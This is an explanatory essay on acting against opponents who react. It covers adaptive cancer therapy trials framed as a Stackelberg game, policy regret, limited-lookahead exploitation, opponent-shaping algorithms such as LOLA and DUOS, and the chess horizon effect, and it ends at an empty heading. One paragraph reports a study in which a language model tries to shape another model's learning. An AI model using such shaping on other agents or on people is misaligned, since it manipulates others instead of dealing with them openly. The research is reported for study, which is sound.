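Doctors usually treat cancer that has spread with the highest drug dose the patient can tolerate, and continue until the tumour grows again. This shrinks the tumour at first, but it does so by killing the drug-sensitive cells, which compete with resistant cells for space and nutrients. Without that competition, the resistant cells can multiply freely, a process known as competitive release.

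Adaptive therapy stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. It relies on resistance being a disadvantage to a cell when there is no drug, so that sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones. The tumour grows back, but it still consists mostly of cells that the drug can kill.

Staňková, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory*, described treatment as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The physician leads and can predict how the tumour will respond, while the cancer cells can't anticipate treatments and adapt only to those they have already encountered. A physician who changes the drug only after the tumour grows loses this advantage, because the physician is then responding to the tumour. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* summarises the alternative that Staňková and colleagues recommend,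 which is to set an explicit goal for the treatment, plan for resistance in advance, and use each patient's response to correct the model.

In one version of the game in *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, the physician chooses a dose m between 0 and 1, where 1 is the maximum tolerable dose. The numbers of sensitive and resistant cells and the strength of the resistance then change in response. As the leader, the physician predicts where each dose would eventually lead and picks the one with the best outcome. A myopic physician would pick the dose that shrinks the tumour fastest today, which is 1. The leader's method is a search that includes the tumour's reply, so its success depends on the accuracy of its model of that reply.

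Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, reported a pilot trial at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. The men had prostate cancer that had spread and kept growing despite treatment to suppress testosterone. They took abiraterone, which blocks an enzyme that tumour cells use to make their own testosterone. Doctors tracked each tumour through PSA, a protein in the blood. Only men whose PSA had already halved on abiraterone could join. Doctors stopped the drug when a man's PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when his PSA returned to its starting level.

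Eleven men had been in the trial long enough for this first analysis, and scans showed progression in one of them. Because most of the men had not progressed, Zhang and colleagues could give only a lower bound of 27 months for the median time to progression. The men had taken an average of 47% of the standard dose. In an earlier trial of continuous abiraterone with 546 patients, the median time to progression was 16.5 months.

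The follow-up, *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone in metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022), compared 17 men on adaptive treatment with 16 on continuous treatment at the same hospital.

| | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
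| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still in the trial without progression | 4 | 0 |

These differences are large, and the adaptive group spent 46% of its time off the drug, but the study wasn't randomized. Zhang and colleagues chose the comparison patients from hospital records, selecting men who met the trial's criteria but had received continuous treatment. The measure of progression may also favour the adaptive group. If a man's cancer grew on a scan during a break from the drug, he restarted abiraterone and could stay in the trial if the drug worked, whereas men on continuous treatment had no breaks. Survival data avoid that problem, and the death rate in the adaptive group was 0.41 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). However, the interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between the two groups of men.

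Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, had already made the main objections to the first report. The report gave no information on several blood measures that predict how men do on abiraterone. The comparison with the 546 patients was also unfair, because that trial had not selected men who were already responding to the drug. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a proper randomised trial had produced results.

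In *Response to Mistry* (2021), Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues accepted that their controls were imperfect. They showed that the two Moffitt groups were similar in tumour grade, starting PSA and where the cancer had spread, but doctors had not routinely measured LDH in the blood of the comparison group. Similar averages in groups this small can't rule out that the men who joined the trial were healthier in some other way. The result is promising, but Mistry is right that this evidence doesn't establish that adaptive treatment works better.

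The mathematical model explains how it could work. In the 2022 version, resistant cells multiply at a rate proportional to

1 − (R + 6S) / 10,000

where R and S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, and 10,000 is an arbitrary ceiling on the population. The 6 means that one sensitive cell holds the resistant population back as much as six resistant cells would. While R is small, the resistant cells die out gradually as long as S stays above about 1,670. The drug lowers the ceiling for sensitive cells to 1,000. Treatment that goes on too long therefore pushes S below the level that keeps resistance in check.

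By this account, many men in the adaptive group had too much treatment. The trial required scans to confirm each response, but scans took place only every three months, so some men stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had halved. In simulations, stopping after a 20% fall in PSA improved the outcome, and waiting for an 80% fall made control fail sooner. Before the trial, however, Zhang and colleagues had assumed a value of about 2, with which treatment eventually fails in the model. They estimated the value of 6 from the same patients, so the simulations are a reason to test earlier stopping but not separate evidence for it.

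An earlier randomised trial compared intermittent with continuous hormone treatment in men at an earlier stage of the disease, and neither did better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trial's schedule, which began with eight months of continuous treatment. In their simulations, few sensitive cells were left after those eight months. If that is correct, taking less of the drug achieves little by itself, and the benefit comes from stopping while these protective cells remain. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the result was known.

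Zhang and colleagues had planned their own randomised trial, but doctors began using abiraterone at an earlier stage of the disease, and the team moved to a new trial in patients at that stage. The test that Mistry asked for is now under way in *ANZadapt*, a trial in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands that randomly assigns men to adaptive or continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. Its registration gives a planned size of 168 patients. ANZUP, the cancer trials group that leads the trial, lists it as in follow-up and gives no results. *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, by Maini, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), reanalyses older patient data without randomisation, so it doesn't settle the matter.

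Research on ovarian cancer also offers some support. Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, found that adaptive dosing made the drug carboplatin more effective in mice without a higher daily dose. They traced the benefit to the lower fitness of resistant cells, an assumption the whole approach depends on.

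Holding back treatment can also endanger the patient. Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, warn that a tumour left to regrow may mutate faster, spread to new places and cause severe symptoms. The case for restraint is weakest where a cure is possible, because a tumour with no surviving cells can't evolve resistance. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Unveil New Treatment Strategy That Could Outsmart Cancer* (2026) describes a modelling study by Robert Noble and colleagues that recommends almost the opposite approach for such cases, in which the doctor switches to a second drug while the first is still shrinking the tumour, before cells resistant to both can appear. In the models this generally did better than standard care, although two drugs were likely to cure only relatively small tumours.

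## Theory of opponents who react to what the agent does

An agent's mistake is a loss compared with some alternative, but the opponent might have answered that alternative differently. The doctors in the prostate cancer studies needed a comparison group because of the same problem, since they couldn't see how the same tumour would have responded to a different treatment schedule. An evaluator who ignores how the opponent's replies would have changed may conclude that a ruinous plan contains no mistakes.

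### Two kinds of regret

Researchers often measure how well an agent learns over repeated rounds by its regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and researchers say the agent has "no regret".

The result depends on what happens to the opponent's moves when the alternative action replaces the real ones. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t. It can depend on all the agent's actions so far, because the opponent may be reacting to them. The standard measure, external regret, changes only the current action:

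max over a of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

This works well for an opponent who doesn't react, such as the weather. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that it makes little sense otherwise. It describes an impossible situation in which the opponent responds to the agent's real moves while the agent secretly plays different ones. They proposed policy regret, which compares the agent with what a fixed action would have earned if the agent had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to that:

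max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

If the agent chooses at random, both measures use averages over its choices.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move.

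Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other T − 1 rounds, for a total of T + 4. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects T − 1 times. Against that fixed sequence of moves, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the agent's external regret is zero. But tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating with an agent that always cooperated, and that agent would have earned 3T. The defector's policy regret is therefore 3T − (T + 4) = 2T − 4.

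| Plan over 100 rounds | Points earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

External regret ranks the two plans in the wrong order. The cooperator has a regret of 200 points for not defecting, because the measure is calculated as if the opponent would still have cooperated a hundred times. In fact, the opponent would have stopped after the first defection. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that keeps its regret low by repeating an action that the opponent always punishes in the next round. The punishment makes every alternative look equally bad, so they write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

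In this game, no plan can both have no external regret and earn a high reward against tit-for-tat. Whatever tit-for-tat does in a given round, defecting earns at least 1 more in that round than cooperating, so each cooperation adds at least 1 to the agent's external regret relative to always defecting. An agent can have no external regret only if it almost never cooperates, and then it earns about 1 a round instead of the 3 it could earn by cooperating.

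### What an agent can guarantee

An agent can't guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved this with an opponent whose behaviour depends on the agent's first move. Suppose the agent has ten actions. At least one of them has a 10% or greater chance of being its first. The opponent picks that action in advance. If the agent starts with it, the agent loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it never loses anything. The agent's expected total loss over T rounds is therefore at least (T − 1)/10, while always playing any one of the other nine actions would have lost nothing. Its external regret is zero, because changing its action in any later round would not have reduced its loss.

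Learning can't solve this problem because the agent has already made the one choice that matters by the time it suffers its first loss. It could learn from the mistake but can't undo it, just as it couldn't undo building on wild land.

The problem is much easier if the opponent reacts only to the agent's last m moves, as tit-for-tat does with m = 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari adapted an ordinary learning algorithm to this case. Their method divides the T rounds into blocks, called mini-batches, and the agent repeats one action throughout each block. At the end of each block, the algorithm receives only the block's average result and chooses the action for the next block.

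This works because after m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action and behaves as if the agent had always played it. The remaining rounds therefore measure the payoff of always playing that action, which is the payoff policy regret uses for comparison. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of 47 rounds, a block of defection that follows cooperation averages about 1.09 points, and a block of cooperation that follows defection averages about 2.94. A learner that sees these averages finds cooperation better, although it would always find defection better if it saw single rounds.

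Longer blocks reduce the share of misleading rounds but leave fewer blocks to learn from. If the original algorithm's external regret after J rounds is at most R(J), and the block length τ is greater than m, the policy regret of the new method is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

when rewards or losses lie between 0 and 1. The first part is the ordinary cost of learning, multiplied by τ because each choice now lasts τ rounds. The second covers the m misleading rounds at the start of each block, and the last covers any rounds left over.

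For choosing among k actions, Arora, Dekel and Tewari applied this to EXP3, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Its external regret grows as √J, so the first part of the bound grows as √(Tτ) and the second as T/τ. The two balance when τ grows as T^(1/3), and the policy regret is then at most about

(m + 1) × (7k ln k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With two actions and m = 1, the bound allows an average shortfall of about 0.43 a round after a thousand rounds, and 0.043 after a million. Always defecting against tit-for-tat loses about 0.4 a round on the same scale, where 5 points count as 1, so the guarantee is useful only for the longer game. The agent doesn't need to know m, but the bound doesn't cover an opponent whose memory is as long as a block.

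Arora, Dekel and Tewari didn't know whether a better method could beat the T^(2/3) rate. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, report that Dekel and colleagues proved a matching lower bound in 2014, which means no method can beat that rate, even when the opponent only penalizes the agent for switching actions. Opponents who react are therefore harder to learn against than the √T rate for ordinary regret suggests.

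### When the two measures agree

Keeping policy regret low doesn't keep external regret low, even though policy regret looks like a stricter version of it. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues state a theorem that the conflict seen with tit-for-tat, where any play that does well on one measure must do badly on the other, also occurs for memories of two or more moves.

They sketch the proof with a game that gives a reward of 1/2 for playing the same action three times in a row, 1 for changing after two equal actions, and 0 whenever the previous two actions differed. They argue that never changing is the best plan but has high external regret. This doesn't quite work as sketched, because an agent that changes every second round receives 1 and 0 alternately, so it also averages 1/2, and it has no external regret. Raising the reward for repetition from 1/2 to 0.6 fixes the example.

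Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such games are unlikely when the opponent is pursuing its own interests instead of trying to cause regret. They proved that the conflict disappears if both players use no-external-regret algorithms that are also stable, meaning that changing the last few moves in an algorithm's input hardly affects what it does next. A stable opponent would barely react to a short deviation, so treating its moves as fixed does little harm. EXP3 is stable, but tit-for-tat isn't, because its next move depends entirely on the other player's last one.

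A player with no policy regret can still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners both end up defecting and earn 1 point a round. Neither could have done better with a fixed action, because the other would have learned to exploit a player who always cooperated. To earn 3 points a round, a player would need a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the other side, and no single repeated action can do that.

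Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended the theory to richer strategies and to games in which players see only part of the state. The learner picks a policy for a whole episode, which can respond to everything the learner sees during that episode. The opponent then responds to the learner's last m policies. Arora's algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, selects the model with the highest predicted reward and plays the best policy under that model. It continues for up to twice as long each time, but stops early if the data contradict the model.

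The algorithm's policy regret grows roughly as √T, slower than the T^(2/3) of the mini-batch method. This is consistent with the lower bound because the algorithm relies on stronger assumptions. The opponent must respond to the learner's recent policies by a fixed rule, and the response must change smoothly as those policies change. A few steps of observation must also be enough to show that a model of the environment is wrong. The learner can then estimate the opponent's reaction in the same way as the rules of the game. It also changes policy rarely, so it seldom has to wait for the opponent's memory to clear. Arora proved that no algorithm can improve on √T here, even against an opponent who doesn't react at all.

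An opponent whose response is smooth cannot ignore small changes in the learner's behavior and then retaliate severely once that behavior crosses a threshold. The result is therefore least relevant to the sudden punishments that a short-sighted agent is most likely to miss.

### Exploiting a player who looks a few steps ahead

These guarantees assume the agent has many rounds to learn how its opponent reacts. In a single game, an opponent who knows how far ahead the agent looks can exploit that limit. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) studies how much such an opponent can gain when players also hide information from each other, as in poker.

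In their model, a rational player who can analyse the whole game faces a player with limited lookahead. The rational player commits to a strategy first, like the physician in the cancer treatment game. At each turn, the limited player looks k steps ahead, scores the positions there with an evaluation function, and picks the action with the highest average score. When calculating these averages, the limited player knows the rational player's strategy and weighs every position that fits what they have seen. They therefore predict replies within the horizon correctly, which rules out one of the three faults from the made-up game. They can go wrong only through where the search stops and how they score the positions there.

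Finding the rational player's best strategy can be easy or very hard, depending on small details:

| What the limited player sees | Lookahead | How the limited player breaks ties | Finding the best strategy to commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 step | By a fixed rule, or against the rational player | Polynomial time |
| Everything | 1 step | In the rational player's favour | NP-hard |
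| Everything | 2 steps or more | Any way | NP-hard |
| Only part of the position | 1 step | Any way | NP-hard |

"Polynomial time" means that the computing time grows moderately with the size of the game. For an NP-hard problem, nobody knows a method that avoids extremely rapid growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A limited player who sees everything and looks one step ahead is easy to plan against, because it has a fixed preference at every position and the rational player can list these preferences. A limited player who looks two steps ahead also considers the rational player's next move, so every move the rational player commits to changes what the limited player will do earlier. Kroer and Sandholm showed that choosing all these moves together can be as hard as the standard logic problem of setting many true-or-false variables to satisfy a long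 list of conditions.

Computational hardness gives a short-sighted player only limited protection, because it applies to finding the best possible exploitation in the worst case, and an opponent may profit from a much cruder plan. Kroer and Sandholm computed optimal strategies for Kuhn poker, a three-card game, in under 0.2 seconds each. Most cases of a slightly larger game with two kings and two jacks took under two seconds, but a version of Leduc poker with 1,935 positions was still unsolved after two hours.

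The researchers gave the limited player a generous evaluation function. It scored each position at its exact value in an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The researchers then added random errors of various sizes to these scores and averaged the results over at least 1,000 runs for each setting.

Even with no errors, the rational player, moving first, could exploit a one-step player in Kuhn poker, while a two-step player obtained the full value of the game. As the errors grew, the rational player won more against both. In the game with kings and jacks, the two-step player did significantly better than the one-step player when errors were small. When each position had its own independent error, this advantage almost disappeared at high error levels. That fits the earlier point that deeper search helps only if the scores it reaches are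 worth comparing.

A single agent in a known environment doesn't need to search if it has a perfect score for each action. But Kroer and Sandholm proved with a counterexample that exact equilibrium values aren't sufficient in general when information is hidden. This is probably because the values assume equilibrium play from each position onwards. If a rational opponent plans to play differently beyond the limited player's horizon, the values are wrong and the limited player can't foresee the change.

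The rational player in these experiments knows the limited player's evaluation function exactly. Kroer and Sandholm warn that a player who misjudges this function may be exploited in turn. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the losses from short-sightedness than to a forecast of what a typical opponent would gain.

### How much a deeper search reduces exploitability

Exploitability is a more general measure of this weakness that doesn't require a particular opponent. It is how much more an opponent gets by playing the best response to a strategy than it would get in equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in small games, but in large ones they usually train an adversary and measure how much it wins.

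Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023), in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, tested whether search repairs the mistakes of a trained neural network. In one late position of Battleships on a small board, only five squares were sensible targets, but after three days of training, the network without search chose one of them less than 45% of the time.

In a game with hidden information, a player who searches only the positions that fit their own private information assumes that the opponent knows that information too. In the Battleships position, a player searching this way would conclude that the opponent was about to sink their last ship and that every move lost, so they might as well shoot at random. Kubíček and colleagues therefore search from every position consistent with what both players can see.

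Their method also deals with the problem at the horizon that Kroer and Sandholm found. At each position where the lookahead ends, it lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the game, instead of giving the position one value. A plan scores well only if it works against all of them. The poker program Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker, used an earlier form of this idea.

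Kubíček and colleagues tested search depth in Goofspiel with five cards, a game in which each player secretly bids a card for a prize, the higher bid wins it, and nobody can use the same card twice. They trained ten networks and measured exploitability every 500 training steps, up to 75,000. At depth one, the search stopped after each player made one more bid. Searches of depth two and three produced similar exploitability, and both produced lower exploitability than depth one or the network alone.

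The third step may have brought no clear gain because the game is so small. After three bids, each player has only two cards left and one real decision to make, so a depth-three search from the start already covers nearly the whole game. The same study also tested Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, but there the search split the game where the dealer reveals a shared card, so those results don't compare depths. In both games, exploitability with search was no higher than the network's.

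In games too large to compute exploitability exactly, Kubíček and colleagues played the network with search against the network without it. The network with search won by an average of 0.42 a game in Battleships on a seven-by-seven board, but by only 0.035 in thirteen-card Goofspiel with prizes in descending order. They attribute the difference to the program searching less often in Goofspiel, where most positions were too large. These matches show that search helps against one opponent, which is weaker evidence than a fall in exploitability.

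### Anticipating how the other side will learn

An opponent may also react by learning, so that its strategy changes from game to game, partly because of what the agent does. A naive learner ignores this and, after each game, adjusts its strategy in the direction that would most improve its own return, assuming the other player's strategy stays the same. External regret is calculated under the same assumption.

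Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an update rule, known as LOLA, that looks one learning step ahead. Suppose each player's strategy depends on one adjustable number, θ₁ for the agent and θ₂ for the opponent, and that V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ by δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁, where δ is the size of its steps. LOLA works out a different change:

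1. It predicts the opponent's next update by assuming that the opponent is a naive learner with step size η. The predicted change is Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.
2. It aims to maximise its return after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), instead of its present return.
3. For a small update, this is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
4. It works out how this sum changes with θ₁, including the effect of θ₁ on the opponent's update Δθ₂.

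The agent then changes θ₁ by

δ × [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ]

The first part is the naive update. In the second part, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent benefits when the opponent's number rises, and the last factor measures how much the agent's number affects the opponent's incentive to raise the opponent's number. With many adjustable numbers, the same formula uses vectors and matrices.

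The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can illustrate this. Let y be the chance that the opponent cooperates in any round. The agent returns the opponent's last cooperation with probability x and otherwise defects. The long-run average returns per round are

V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy²
V₂ = 1 + 4xy − y − xy²

Suppose x and y are both 0.5. Returning cooperation lowers the agent's immediate payoff, and ∂V₁/∂x is −0.75, so a naive learner lowers x. Once x falls below about a third, the opponent no longer benefits from cooperating and starts to lower y as well. Both players move towards defection.

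LOLA adds the second part. The agent gains 3 for each unit increase in y, and each unit increase in x raises the opponent's incentive to cooperate by 3. The total is −0.75 + 9η, which is positive if η is greater than 1/12. An agent that expects the opponent to learn faster than that becomes more willing to return cooperation, because it takes into account its effect on what the opponent will learn.

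Foerster and colleagues found the same pattern in the full repeated game, where each player's strategy depends on both players' last moves. Across 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the result surprised the researchers because other trained agents had kept defecting in this game.

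LOLA agents also scored higher than naive learners in head-to-head play, and had the highest average return in a tournament of learning algorithms. Foerster and colleagues tried opponents that anticipated LOLA's update, but these gained nothing extra. LOLA agents also cooperated in a simple grid game, even when they had to estimate each other's strategies from observed behaviour.

### Where LOLA fails, and its successors

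A LOLA agent looks one update ahead and assumes that its opponent doesn't look ahead at all. When two LOLA agents play each other, both are therefore wrong. *COLA* (2022) calls this inconsistent and describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces a related failure to agents that push ahead because they expect the opponent to give way. LOLA agents can then move away from a stable outcome where both should have stopped. The paper's remedy restores a part of the calculation that Foerster and colleagues had left out, which is how a change in θ₁ alters the agent's benefit from the opponent's update.

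LOLA's tit-for-tat result also came from strategies simple enough to write as a short table of probabilities. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity when neural networks represent the strategies. Two networks can behave identically but have different parameters, and LOLA's update depends on the parameters. An agent that has to infer its opponent's network from the opponent's behaviour could therefore update differently against opponents that play the same way.

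Later methods look further ahead and depend less on a model of the opponent. M-FOS, from 2022, treats a series of matches as one long game in which each move is the choice of a strategy for the next match. It learns by trial and error how its choices affect the opponent over many updates, so it needs no formula for how the opponent learns. Other methods, such as SHAPER and the one in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), use networks with memory that choose actions based on their own history of play.

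*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes itself as the first investigation of opponent shaping with language models. It adapts the model-free approach by putting the structured information the method needs into a prompt in ordinary language. One model, the shaper, then tries to alter how the other learns. The paper reports that the models can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. This extends the effect to a new kind of learner, but it doesn't establish that language models shape opponents without being trained to do so.

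In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use training to find the update rule itself. After each match, a network in their system, DUOS, updates the agent's strategy based on the agent's own experience. Training rewards high returns over a whole series of matches. DUOS first plays copies of itself, naive learners and two fixed strategies, then opponents trained to exploit it. In use, it has no access to the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule.

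The tournament results below are scaled from 0 for the worst entrant in each game to 1 for the best. The LOLA version estimates the opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS separately for the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, and used the prisoner's dilemma rule unchanged in the other two games. Some entrants played only some of the games and are not shown.

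| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| LOLA | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

LOLA performs well for a method from 2017, although it uses more information than DUOS. The developers of the winning method produced the ranking and excluded two rival methods whose published results they couldn't reproduce.

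In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner began by cooperating in about half the rounds against DUOS. By the end of 50 matches, it was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. Each update would have increased the naive learner's reward if DUOS had stayed the same, but together the updates halved its reward per round.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the naive learner cooperated because DUOS changed its behaviour over the series. When they replayed the series with DUOS playing its final strategy throughout, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The sequence of changes had therefore led the learner to cooperate, which is good evidence that DUOS shapes its opponent. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% cooperation.

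This ability didn't carry over to the Coin Game, in which two players compete for coins on a grid. There, training found a rule almost identical to an ordinary learning rule, and DUOS came third of five. Lee and colleagues suspect that the rule's form was too restrictive, since in that game it could only shrink an ordinary update or reverse its direction.

Anticipating one kind of opponent can also make an agent worse against another. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Going straight earns the highest score if the other driver swerves, but both get nothing if neither swerves. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained against naive learners, and in the tournament they went straight. DUOS didn't swerve for them, so the cars mostly crashed. SHAPER and M-FOS also had the lowest scores in Chicken when they played against copies of themselves.

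## The horizon effect in chess programs

An opponent who knows how far an agent looks ahead can exploit that limit, but early chess programs often hurt their own positions even without such an opponent. A program that was about to lose a bishop would give away a pawn, then a rook for a lesser piece, and then lose the bishop anyway. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, named this the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that stops the search.

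*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), a doctoral thesis, gave the fuller account. The best programs of the time searched about five plies and then scored the position. For such a program, Berliner wrote, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". His simplest example is a one-ply search in which White's queen can take a defended rook. The program takes the rook because no other move makes the material equal, but its search stops before Black's reply, which captures the queen.

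### Searching on until the position is quiet

Programmers already had a repair for this case. As *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out, Shannon had warned in 1950 that a simple evaluation function works only in relatively quiescent positions. Quiescence search therefore continues past the horizon, but usually only with captures:

```
quiesce(position):
    best = evaluate(position)        (stand pat: capture nothing)
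    for each capture the side to move can make:
        score = −quiesce(position after the capture)
        if score > best: best = score
    return best
```

Each score is from the viewpoint of the side to move, so the minus sign converts the opponent's score. In the queen example, Black can stand pat with equal material or take the queen and lead by 9 points. The search now gives White's capture a score of −9, so the program avoids it.

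The option to stand pat exists because captures are voluntary. Without it, a player whose only capture was to take a defended pawn with the queen would seem to be losing the queen. Standing pat assumes that the player has some quiet move at least as good as doing nothing. A player in check may have no such move, which is one reason the usual definition of a quiet chess position, given in *Research Re* (2024), requires no check as well as no available captures.

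Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, wrote that a quiescence search should ideally also include some checks and the advance of pawns close to promotion. Each addition slows the search. UC Irvine's course notes on game programming, *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), warn that checks can go on forever, whereas captures run out because each one removes a piece. But leaving moves out also causes problems, and Marsland found the simple methods poor at handling threats of checkmate and forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A fork often begins with a quiet move, so a search restricted to captures never considers it.

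Berliner's main point was that quiescence search does not eliminate the horizon effect. With quiescence search, the program follows one set of rules before the horizon and a narrower set after it. If the opponent's threat depends on a quiet move, the program can delay that move until the narrower rules apply, and the loss then drops out of its calculations.

### The doomed bishop

Berliner used the term "negative horizon effect" for cases where delaying moves hide a loss they can't prevent, or make something unattainable seem attainable. His main example has a white bishop on a4. Friedel (2020) works through the example in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*.

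A black pawn on b5 attacks the bishop. If the bishop retreats to b3, another black pawn advances from c5 to c4 and traps it there. White can also advance a pawn from e4 to e5, attacking a black knight on f6. Black can then take that pawn with a pawn from d6.

Suppose the program searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search that considers only captures. The scores below count a pawn as 1, a bishop or knight as 3 and a rook as 5. For simplicity, they leave out any pawn that White gets in return for the bishop.

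| White's move | Black's reply | White's next move | What the captures then show | Score for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3 | Pawn to c4 | Anything | Black wins the bishop | −3 |
| Pawn to e5 | Pawn takes bishop | Pawn takes knight | A piece for a piece | About 0 |
| Pawn to e5 | Pawn takes pawn | Bishop to b3 | No capture wins the bishop | −1 |

Black's better answer to the pawn advance is to take the pawn, so minimax values the advance at −1 and the immediate retreat at −3, and the program advances the pawn. But the −1 is wrong, because Black can still play the pawn to c4 on the next move. The search misses this only because the advance and its capture use up two of the three plies, which makes pawn to c4 the fourth ply. The quiescence search skips that move because it isn't a capture.

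On the next turn, White is a pawn down and the bishop is still doomed. Accepting its loss would bring White's total loss to 4 points. White can instead take a black bishop on d7 with a rook, let the knight recapture, and then retreat the doomed bishop to b3. Trading a rook for a bishop loses 2 points, so this line appears to bring the total to only 3. The program chooses it, and Black then traps the bishop. White has now lost 6 points, but would have lost only 3 by giving up the bishop at the start.

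A sacrifice of value c therefore looks worthwhile whenever c is less than the loss L that it pushes beyond the search horizon. The program repeats this comparison every turn without counting what it has already sacrificed. If the original loss still happens after n such sacrifices, the total loss is L + nc, and the comparison places no limit on n. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

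The program correctly predicts every reply within its three plies. Its error is one of the three faults that can make an agent take too much, and it combines a search that stops too early with an evaluation that scores a trapped bishop as a safe one.

### Why forcing moves hide the loss

A delaying move works only if the opponent has to answer it. If White made an idle move in the bishop position, Black would take the bishop within the three plies. The pawn advance to e5 works because it threatens a knight.

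Hyatt (2006), in *Re*, a post on a computer chess forum, names checks and captures as the most common horizon-effect moves. A player in check must deal with the check even if they could otherwise take a queen. A player who has just lost a rook usually has to take something back. Each such pair of moves uses up two plies and leaves the original threat in place. A program that stops at a fixed number of plies counts a forced reply toward that limit like any other move.

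UC Irvine's notes give an example in which White's rook needs four moves to reach and capture a trapped black bishop. With Black to move, the capture comes on the eighth ply, so an eight-ply search finds it. Black's best course is probably to give up the bishop for a pawn immediately, which leaves Black with three connected pawns and might allow a draw or even a win. But if Black first gives check with a pawn and the white king takes it, the loss of the bishop moves to the tenth ply, beyond the search's depth, so the program is likely to throw away the pawns that were its best chance.

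Hyatt objects to calling the effect a simple failure to search far enough. The search compares thousands of lines and picks the highest-scoring one, so if any line pushes the loss beyond the search depth while giving up little, the search will tend to find it. Planner overfitting arises in much the same way.

### Gains taken too early

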